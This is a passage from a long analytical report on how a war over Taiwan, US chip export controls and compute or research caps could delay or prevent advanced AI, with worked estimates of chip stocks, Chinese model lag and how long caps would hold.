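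| 30% | Chance that war pushes transformative AI past 2042 | A severe war is 40% likely, and 75% likely to cause that much delay |

The 20 months mentioned in the first section is the gap between TSMC's technology and that of its rivals. A rival that closed the gap would have a comparable process but far less volume than TSMC, and TSMC's chief executive says a new fab takes two to three years. So 20 months is probably too low an estimate of how long AI companies would be short of chips.

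TSMC's long record of staying ahead is weaker evidence against the figure than it seems. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that companies with billions of dollars to spend have so far failed to catch TSMC, which invests more than $30 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that TSMC will keep its lead until at least 2032. But TSMC's rivals are now trying to catch a company that keeps improving, while after a war that stopped its production they would only have to match what it could do when it stopped.

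The 15-year figure comes from a discussion among American semiconductor specialists in 2022. They argued that Taiwan's most valuable asset is its engineers, who would take a generation to replace, and that fabs elsewhere also depend on Taiwanese supplies. Rebuilding would cost trillions of dollars. One specialist thought new fabs would take at least a few years to build, and their owners would then be a decade behind because they would have to relearn TSMC's methods.

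Those are good reasons to expect a slow recovery, but the figure holds only if nearly everything goes wrong at once. By Bloomberg Economics' estimates, losing Taiwan would leave the world with more than a third of its cutting-edge logic capacity and more than two-thirds of the rest. Output would fall to early-2000s levels only if most of the remaining fabs also stopped, and stayed closed while their owners looked for new suppliers. TSMC has also opened its Arizona fab since 2022, and staff there already run an advanced process. Branwen expected the loss of fabs in one country and its neighbours to delay progress by years rather than decades, because the industry would rebuild elsewhere.

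Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) gives the longest estimate, which is that alternative sources of supply will take decades to build. The estimate comes from a discussion of how Europe can prepare, given how little money and political support its governments have for the task. A wartime shortage would change both, so the estimate is a poor guide to how fast countries would rebuild in an emergency.

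### The 30% chance of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, by 2043, and considered war as one of ten obstacles. They began with other people's forecasts of war. Six superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan at 14% over five years. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance over 15 years is 36%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035.

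Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards a probability of about 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raised their combined estimate to 40% because they thought rapid progress in AI would make war more likely. They gave a severe war a 75% chance of delaying the milestone past 2042. Multiplying 40% by 75% gives 30%, which leaves a 70% chance that war does not delay it that long.

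The 75% depends on how close to the deadline the milestone is due. A three-year delay pushes a milestone due in 2040 past 2042, but a milestone due in 2030 would still arrive with nine years to spare. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would need enormous improvements in hardware, so they expected it to arrive close to 2043 if it arrived by then at all. Forecasters who now expect AI to automate coding around 2030 can't reuse the 75%, even if they agree with the rest of the paper's analysis of war.

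The 40% figure is mostly judgement. The superforecasters put the chance of a war in the five years to July 2026 at 14%. None happened, which was the likely outcome under their forecast and is little evidence about the next five years. Bloomberg Economics considers the chance of war low for now but rising.

### From lost production to lost years

None of these figures measures how long AI would be delayed. One can start to estimate the delay by calculating how much the loss would reduce the installed stock of chips.

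Suppose the installed stock is 1, and that both the stock and yearly sales grow 2.5-fold a year. Planned production for the coming year is then 1.5, which would take the stock to 2.5. If the world loses 80% of that production, it gets only 0.3, and the stock ends the year at 1.3. On the original path it would have reached 1.3 after about three and a half months. It is therefore some eight and a half months, or 0.7 years, behind. In general,

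delay in years = ln(2.5 ÷ S) ÷ ln(2.5), where S = 1 + 1.5 × (1 − share lost)

S is the stock at the end of the lost year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to several losses and shows how much of the delay would remain a year later if production immediately returned to its original schedule.

| Share of one year's planned production lost | Stock at year's end (planned: 2.5) | Delay if the stock then grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay a year later if production returns to its original schedule |
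|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 5.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 80% | 1.3 | 8.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 90% | 1.15 | 10.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 100% | 1.0 | 12 months | 3.6 months |

The last column is realistic for an accident that leaves the fabs intact. After a war, even the second-to-last column may be optimistic, because it requires the remaining fabs to expand as fast as the whole industry did before the war.

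The 80% loss in this example is a share of planned production. Actual output falls from 0.6 in the previous year to 0.3, a drop of only 50%. If a war closed 80% of existing capacity and stopped all expansion, output would fall to 0.12 and the delay would be ten and a half months.

How long the loss lasts matters much more than its exact size. If output stayed at 0.3 a year, the stock would be about 15 months behind after 20 months and more than three years behind after four years. Eventually the stock would stop growing. If chips last five years, an output of 0.3 a year can maintain a stock of only 1.5.

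These are delays in computing power, and the delay to AI could be shorter or longer. If methods kept improving threefold a year, losing 80% of one year's production would set effective compute back about four months instead of eight and a half, though having fewer chips for experiments would probably slow that improvement too. A milestone only a few months away when the war began might not be delayed at all.

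The arithmetic also leaves out the war's effect on investment. Bloomberg Economics warns that share prices and investment in the United States depend heavily on optimism about AI, and that a war could cause a bigger crash than the one in its model. If investors lost confidence, AI companies might order fewer chips even after production recovered. If the stock of computing power doubled each year after the war instead of growing 2.5-fold, a level that had been three years away would arrive 19 months late, more than twice the delay in the table.

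### Could wartime spending or seized chips make up the loss?

A government at war could take chips from other users and give them to one AI project. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. If the American government gave the company's researchers 2.5 times as much compute, they would gain a year's growth at once, more than the eight and a half months lost in the example. The project would then need 25% to 38% of the world's AI compute, and the government would have to take the extra from rival developers, cloud customers and advertising systems. This could make the first advanced AI arrive sooner, even while it slowed almost everyone else.

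The government could do this only once, though, and the armed forces would want some of the same chips. Forcing rival companies to work together might also slow their research for a while. A later section covers the ethics of such measures.

Extra spending would help less, since money can't buy chips that nobody is making. The Manhattan Project cost $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars, by Branwen's account, while OpenAI alone expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A wartime programme would have to be far larger than the Manhattan Project to add much to what AI companies already spend. It could probably do most to shorten the shortage by paying engineers to adapt chip designs for Samsung and Intel and by building packaging plants.

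There is little research on whether military spending could outweigh the loss of chips. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a question on a forecasting site where users bet play money, concerns which effect would be larger. One user replied that a war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the disruption to the chip supply. That seems right if a short war is followed by a long shortage, but it is one person's opinion.

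China could not expect to make up its own losses by capturing TSMC's fabs. The think tank Defense Priorities argues that China has no substitutes for the supplies the fabs get from the United States and its allies. Without those supplies, China could not keep the fabs running. Many of the engineers might also refuse to work under Chinese control.

### Who would gain on whom?

A war that delayed AI everywhere could still change which country was ahead. In Bloomberg Economics' scenario, Chinese industry loses only 30% of its chip supply because China keeps the chips it would otherwise have exported. Manufacturers elsewhere cut production by 65% to 75%. These figures cover all kinds of chips, but they suggest that China would lose a smaller share of its supply than its rivals.

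Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* reports a starker version of this argument. The analyst puts Taiwan at 22% of world chip capacity, South Korea at 28% and China at 12%, and says China's share would rise to about a third if the other two dropped out, though on these figures it would be 24%. Most of this capacity makes ordinary chips, so holding a large share of it would not help China train frontier AI.

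AI developers' computing power depends on the chips they already have as well as on new production. Suppose American developers had eight times as much computing power as Chinese ones when a war began. If the American stock then grew 1.3-fold a year and the Chinese stock doubled each year, China would need nearly five years to catch up. TrendForce cites industry experts who fear that the United States would eventually lose its lead if it had to rely on Intel for its chips. That could happen, but the example suggests it would take years. The Chinese stock might also not double each year, because Chinese developers depend on chips from Taiwan too, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling them chips.

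A lead in capability could disappear sooner. If capability depended only on compute and Chinese developers lost no chips, an American delay of eight and a half months would turn the seven-month lead that Finke estimates into a deficit of about six weeks. The global delay would then be only seven months. If Chinese developers lost the same proportion of their chips, the American lead would remain and the global delay would be the full eight and a half months.

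### Why most AI forecasts leave the war out

Most AI forecasts extrapolate from past trends in computing power and don't include a war over Taiwan. Scenarios that do include a war usually depict one fought over AI. Yet China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI boom, and a crisis could begin for reasons unrelated to AI.

For forecasters who expect advanced AI soon, leaving the war out makes little difference to the median date. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the forecaster. At the superforecasters' rate of 14% over five years, the chance of a war starting is about 4% before the earlier date and 10% before the later one, and some of those wars would start too late to affect when the Automated Coder arrives.

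Leaving out the risk of war matters more for later dates. A forecaster who sees a fair chance that advanced AI won't arrive until 2040 assumes 14 years of steady chip supply, but at the same rate, the chance of a war in that time is about one in three. Ignoring this would make the late part of the forecast too optimistic about progress, even if the median hardly moved.

Treating war as an independent risk in a forecast would also be a problem, because the chance of war may depend on how fast AI advances. An article in Lawfare suggests that rapid progress in American labs and continued export controls could make Chinese leaders take advanced AI more seriously, and so change their thinking about Taiwan. War would then be most likely in the futures where AI was advancing fastest, and a single yearly probability would be too low for those futures and too high for others. A forecaster could avoid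 choosing a probability by publishing two sets of dates, one with a war in a given year and one without.

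## Have export controls on chips slowed AI in China, or anywhere else?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have probably set Chinese developers back by a few months. They don't appear to have delayed the most capable AI systems, which American companies build, and may have brought those systems forward slightly by leaving more chips for American buyers.

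### Four years of controls

The first American controls on chipmaking equipment for China date from 2019, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, added AI chips in 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and a law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), give dates for most of the main steps:

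| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of chips above a set performance, and of equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Tightened the chip limits and restricted more kinds of equipment |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, then announced in May that it would not enforce it |
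| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then relented in July |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to five more countries |

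The 2023 equipment rules also covered 21 countries besides China and Macau, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad, although their overseas branches needed licences to buy them, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

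The rule applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, roughly 750 H100s according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies. A developer could still spread small experiments over several unconnected sites, but a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the rule should mainly affect flagship models.

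### Why China's lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls

Chinese models trail American ones, but some of that lag would probably exist without controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they have less to spend on chips. But Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying that the problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

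Training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, shortens the lag. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation. If distillation does help, the lag will grow as American companies get better at blocking it, even if the chip supply doesn't change.

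Stockpiles can hide the effect of a control for a year or more. Before the December 2024 restrictions, Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1 million to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Comparing Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would therefore have given the false impression that the HBM controls did nothing.

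A sound counterfactual would remove the controls and keep everything they did not cause the same. Chinese developers would have the same money, staff and electricity, and the same opportunities to learn from American models. Smuggling, renting and some of Huawei's growth would have to change, because they are partly responses to the controls. A company that could buy Nvidia's chips legally would have bought fewer from smugglers, so adding legal sales to its existing stock would overstate how many chips the controls had kept from it.

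The analyst also has to say where the extra chips would have come from, since in a shortage some would otherwise have gone to American buyers. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in mid-2025, China restricted imports of the chip, so lifting the American controls might not have brought in many chips since then.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

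Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimated their number in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is discovered. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000.

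Combining the methods gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and three times what China gained from legal H20 imports. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

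Smuggling has therefore weakened the controls a good deal from China's point of view, but it has hardly changed the balance with the United States, because 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the world's stock. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for which there is no comparable figure.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The controls were in force for that whole period, so the index has no gap from before them for comparison.

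Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. Business Today (2026) cites the report's figure for March 2026, when Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%. This conflicts less with Epoch AI's finding than it seems to, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, scored eight points below the best closed ones. That difference was about 5% of the score of a leading model such as GPT-5.2 Pro, and it corresponded to a lag of four months.

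The lag also depends on how it is measured, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the last American model it beats but only three months behind the next one up. A straight line between the American scores reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of six months.

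The gap is wider on some tasks than on average. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. On 41 recent flaws in a web browser component, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

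Chinese models may have fallen further behind in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the lag at up to nine months, while a September estimate for open-weight models put it at three to six. On one widely used index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, but the index had just changed its methods, and American companies had just released stronger models. The November rule can't have caused much of the change, because developers had trained these models before it took effect.

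### Could the compute gap explain the lag?

The difference in compute is large enough to explain the whole lag. If the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, China now has as much as the United States had a little over two years ago. But Chinese developers can use methods discovered since then. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a sevenfold gap in compute amounts to about seven months of progress.

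That matches Epoch AI's average partly by luck. Ho's range runs from twofold, which gives a lag of 15 months, to fiftyfold, which gives 5. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers learn of new methods immediately, and it compares whole countries, although frontier developers use only part of each country's chips.

By the same arithmetic, if China would have had twice as much compute without the controls, they account for roughly two and a half months of the lag, or between two and five months across Ho's range. The doubling is a guess, and the estimate would be higher if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed Chinese research.

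The benchmarks may miss part of the effect, because a chip shortage can affect serving users more than training models. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 led several rivals on tests after its release in July 2025, but it ran so slowly that users complained, and the company publicly acknowledged the problem a few days later. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Publishing a model openly partly gets around the shortage, because companies abroad can then run it on their own chips.

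Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use chips more efficiently. SemiAnalysis mentions Chinese methods for serving more users from the same hardware. Discovering such methods may not always take many chips, since Barnett found that a strict compute cap would have ruled out only about half of past innovations. American developers can copy any methods that Chinese companies publish.

### What Huawei can make without foreign memory

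Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each will be much slower. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

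The main limit on Huawei's output is memory. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from China | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

For later years, Epoch AI used forecasts of how many wafers China's memory makers, chiefly CXMT, will devote to HBM. It estimated how much usable memory those wafers would yield and what share Huawei would get, and assumed five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide that year, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

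More memory will help Huawei less over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte rises from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Huawei depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC until at least 2030.

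These limits are stronger evidence that controls work than any comparison of benchmark scores, because each one follows from a particular rule. Huawei used foreign parts when it could get them. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese factories might have trailed foreign factories even without the controls, but Huawei would not have had to rely on domestic ones.

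### What happens when Chinese companies can't rent

The November rule may offer a cleaner test, because it suddenly cut off one source of compute. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next flagship would normally be due around January 2027. Reuters' source now expects it around mid-2027.

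If American progress continued at the same pace and the delayed model was no better than Moonshot had planned, the company would fall six months further behind, so a seven-month lag would become 13 months. But the six-month delay is one anonymous person's estimate of the effect of losing access completely. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Safeguards against distillation have also slowed the company, according to the same report.

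An analyst could easily blame the wrong cause for Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5, which was due in November 2026 but didn't appear. The new rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain why the model wasn't ready that month. One of Reuters' sources blamed safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. The same source thought the rule could push the release into 2027, which would be a separate effect.

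In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to slow post-training, and therefore smaller updates, fairly soon. He expects the loss of rented compute to have more effect on the long pretraining runs behind flagship models.

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems that use its chips. Analysts could therefore compare the two pairs of companies through 2027. Safeguards against distillation affect all four, so if Moonshot and Alibaba slow down more than Z.ai and DeepSeek, the loss of rented chips is the more likely reason. With only four companies, a single failed training run could spoil the comparison. Operators that already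 served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so the full effect of losing rented chips won't show before then.

### Where the withheld chips go

These delays to Chinese developers would not by themselves postpone the first advanced AI system if an American company was going to build it. The controls might even make it arrive sooner, because when the supply of chips is fixed, other buyers can get the chips that Chinese companies can't.

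Suppose the controls don't change world production, all the withheld chips go to the United States, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both countries. China now has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States 72%. The effect of the controls then depends on how much China would have had without them:

| China's share without controls | Setback to Chinese compute | Gain for American compute |
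|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 months | 1 month |
| 20% | 9 months | 2 months |
| 30% | 14 months | 4 months |

The gain in capability would be smaller than the gain in compute. If methods also improved tenfold a year, the two months in the middle row would make American models arrive about two and a half weeks earlier.

The withheld chips may not reach frontier developers. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they also use many for advertising and other services. Some withheld chips sit unused for a while, like the H20s that Nvidia had built for China before the April 2025 restriction. Tom's Hardware reports that the November rule has left data centres in Asia with more computing power than they can rent out.

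Over several years, the controls could also reduce total production, because Chinese orders would have helped pay for new factories. That effect was probably small in 2025 and 2026, when chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill. Chinese retaliation could also delay AI worldwide. According to SemiAnalysis, China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States. The American commerce secretary said that resuming sales of Nvidia's chips was necessary to restart those shipments.

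### The H200 condition as a test

The licensing rule for the H200 restricts the reallocation of supply from American customers to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to certify that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. The exporter may ship China no more than half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

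An exporter could hardly keep these promises if chips were scarce. They would be easy to keep if chips were plentiful, but then refusing to sell to China would do nothing for American developers. By late 2025 the big American designers were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and every H200 needs 141 gigabytes of it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using estimates of this kind to check the condition. The clause on diverted capacity mentions only foundries, which don't make HBM, so memory matters only under the broader promise not to delay American orders. Such a delay would be harder to trace to a particular sale.

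As a rough calculation, suppose Nvidia sold China a million H200s in 2026. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so China would gain a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. With the same amount of memory, Nvidia could have made about 490,000 B300s for American buyers, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

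If China would otherwise end the year with 3 million H100-equivalents and the United States with 36 million, the sale would advance Chinese compute by almost four months and set American compute back by about two weeks. The global delay could be longer if one leading developer bore the whole loss, because a company that ended up with 6 million H100-equivalents instead of 7.2 million would be more than two months behind its plan. Refusing the sale prevents these losses, so in a shortage the controls slightly speed up frontier AI and slow China down.

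Few H200s seem to have reached China. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said China was rejecting the chip. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that shipments stalled. Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for these H200s to its newer Rubin chips. This is the substitution that the argument predicts, but Nvidia made it because of doubts on both sides about whether the sales would go ahead.

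### Do controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

Chinese developers generally prefer Nvidia's chips, so banning those chips sends customers and revenue to Huawei. It also gives Huawei demanding users who find the faults in its software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies kept pushing it to its limits. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, whose chips and software would then help them build better models. On this view, the controls have put China a few months further behind the United States, but they have also created a rival supply chain that the United States won't be able to restrict later.

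*The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that White House officials used this argument in December 2025. They planned to let approved Chinese buyers have chips about 18 months behind the best American ones, which would keep the buyers dependent on Nvidia and slow Huawei down. The best evidence for the argument may be that China turned away the H20 and the H200. Its leaders would have had little reason to do so if they thought imports did no harm to Chinese chipmakers.

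Huawei's sales have certainly grown. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum, estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. The second figure looks high, since Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's AI chip revenue for all of 2025 at $7.5 billion. *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028.

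The main reply is that Huawei has enough customers but too little memory to make more chips. It expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already has. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200 sales would take little business from it, and almost all the computing power they provide would add to China's total.

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should remain. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he says the important measure is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by their quality. He thinks Huawei has probably stalled on quality because it cannot get past 7-nanometre production. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Semafor that Huawei's chips are poor because of export controls, especially the ban on TSMC making advanced chips for the company.

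The argument and the reply are partly about different controls. Banning the sale of finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many anyone can make. As long as those restrictions hold, the money from the extra demand mostly goes to research, software and future factories. The case against the chip ban would be much stronger if China could buy the equipment and memory freely.

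The software also needs more work. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

How much this matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still fewer than Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Faster Chinese self-sufficiency would therefore do little to offset the chips that China loses now if advanced AI arrives by 2030, but by 2040 the controls could plausibly have shrunk the American lead.

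Relaxing the controls may no longer change that outcome. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips, and that the shift will become harder to reverse. Triolo expects 2027 to show whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan's benchmark is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips.

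## Could limits on chips prevent advanced AI, or only delay it?

A shortage of chips can delay advanced AI. Preventing it is harder, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, so the remaining chips are eventually enough. To prevent it, governments would have to limit training and research as well as chips, and they would probably have to start before AI systems could do AI research on their own.

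### Later, not while the limit lasts, or never

People who say that a restriction would "stop" advanced AI may only mean that the restriction would delay it, which any serious shortage can do. They may instead mean that nobody would develop advanced AI while governments enforced the restriction. This is prevention, and it requires a limit that covers every country and keeps up with every improvement in methods. Or they may mean that nobody would ever develop advanced AI. No evidence about chips could show that, because it would require either endless enforcement or that advanced AI be impossible with any amount of computing power.

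A one-time loss of chips can only delay the milestone, because manufacturers rebuild after an earthquake or a war and developers are free to use the new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers a much more extreme case, in which governments dismantle all AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, but it could eventually do so. Even if nobody rebuilt anything, developers could keep improving their methods on the surviving chips.

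Prevention also fails if it leaves out a capable country. By the same draft treaty's estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How long a fixed training cap holds

Suppose that reaching a milestone would take R operations of training with today's methods, and that a treaty limits every training run to C operations. If methods improve g-fold a year, the requirement falls to R ÷ gᵗ after t years. The cap stops working when the requirement has fallen to C, which happens when gᵗ equals R ÷ C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

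years = ln(R ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

For example, if the milestone takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴, the requirement is 1,000 times the cap. The table gives the holding time for this and other ratios, using the range of estimates for algorithmic progress from the earlier section:

| Requirement ÷ cap | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
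| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

Making the cap ten times stricter adds only about two years of delay at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. Nobody knows how much compute advanced AI requires, and a tenfold error in that estimate changes the delay by the same amount. If the requirement were 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest published proposal, which sets its cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, would not prevent advanced AI even when it first took effect.

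The sixtyfold rate is probably too fast for this purpose, because it partly reflects training small models on the outputs of larger ones, and a cap would stop anyone from training new large models. Developers could still use existing large models this way, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

A cap delays a milestone by less time than it holds, because developers would have needed some time to reach the milestone anyway. Suppose they are training with 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap begins and would otherwise have increased their training compute 2.5-fold a year. At threefold progress a year, they would have reached the 10²⁷ milestone in 1.1 years without the cap, so a cap that holds for 6.3 years delays it by 5.1 years. The delay is 2.3 years at tenfold progress and 1.2 years at sixtyfold.

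### What if the limits slow research too?

The formula assumes that methods improve as fast under the cap as they did before. If the cap halved that pace, it would hold for twice as long, or 12.6 years in the threefold case. But a cap on training runs would probably slow research much less than that. Even the GPT-2-sized cap in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, roughly a thousand times tighter than 10²⁴ FLOP, would have left about half of past innovations possible. The cap would, however, end further gains from using the same methods in larger models.

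A law against the research itself could do more. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If researchers mostly do separate work, the pace of progress falls in proportion to the effort. If they often duplicate one another's work, it falls less, perhaps with the square root of the effort. For a requirement 1,000 times the cap and an original pace of threefold a year, the cap would then hold for:

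| Research effort that remains | Pace proportional to effort | Pace proportional to its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 63 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 630 years | 63 years |

Even these figures may be too low, because they assume that constant effort keeps producing the same percentage gain each year. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, improvements get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of progress. If β, the model's parameter for this effect, is 0.5, researchers who continue at today's level of effort would need 56 years to make methods 1,000 times as efficient.

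Advanced AI might not take the centuries shown in the table, though. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. An approach outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start. The few people who kept working illegally might also be unusually able, or have AI systems do most of the work.

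### What if the cap has to fall?

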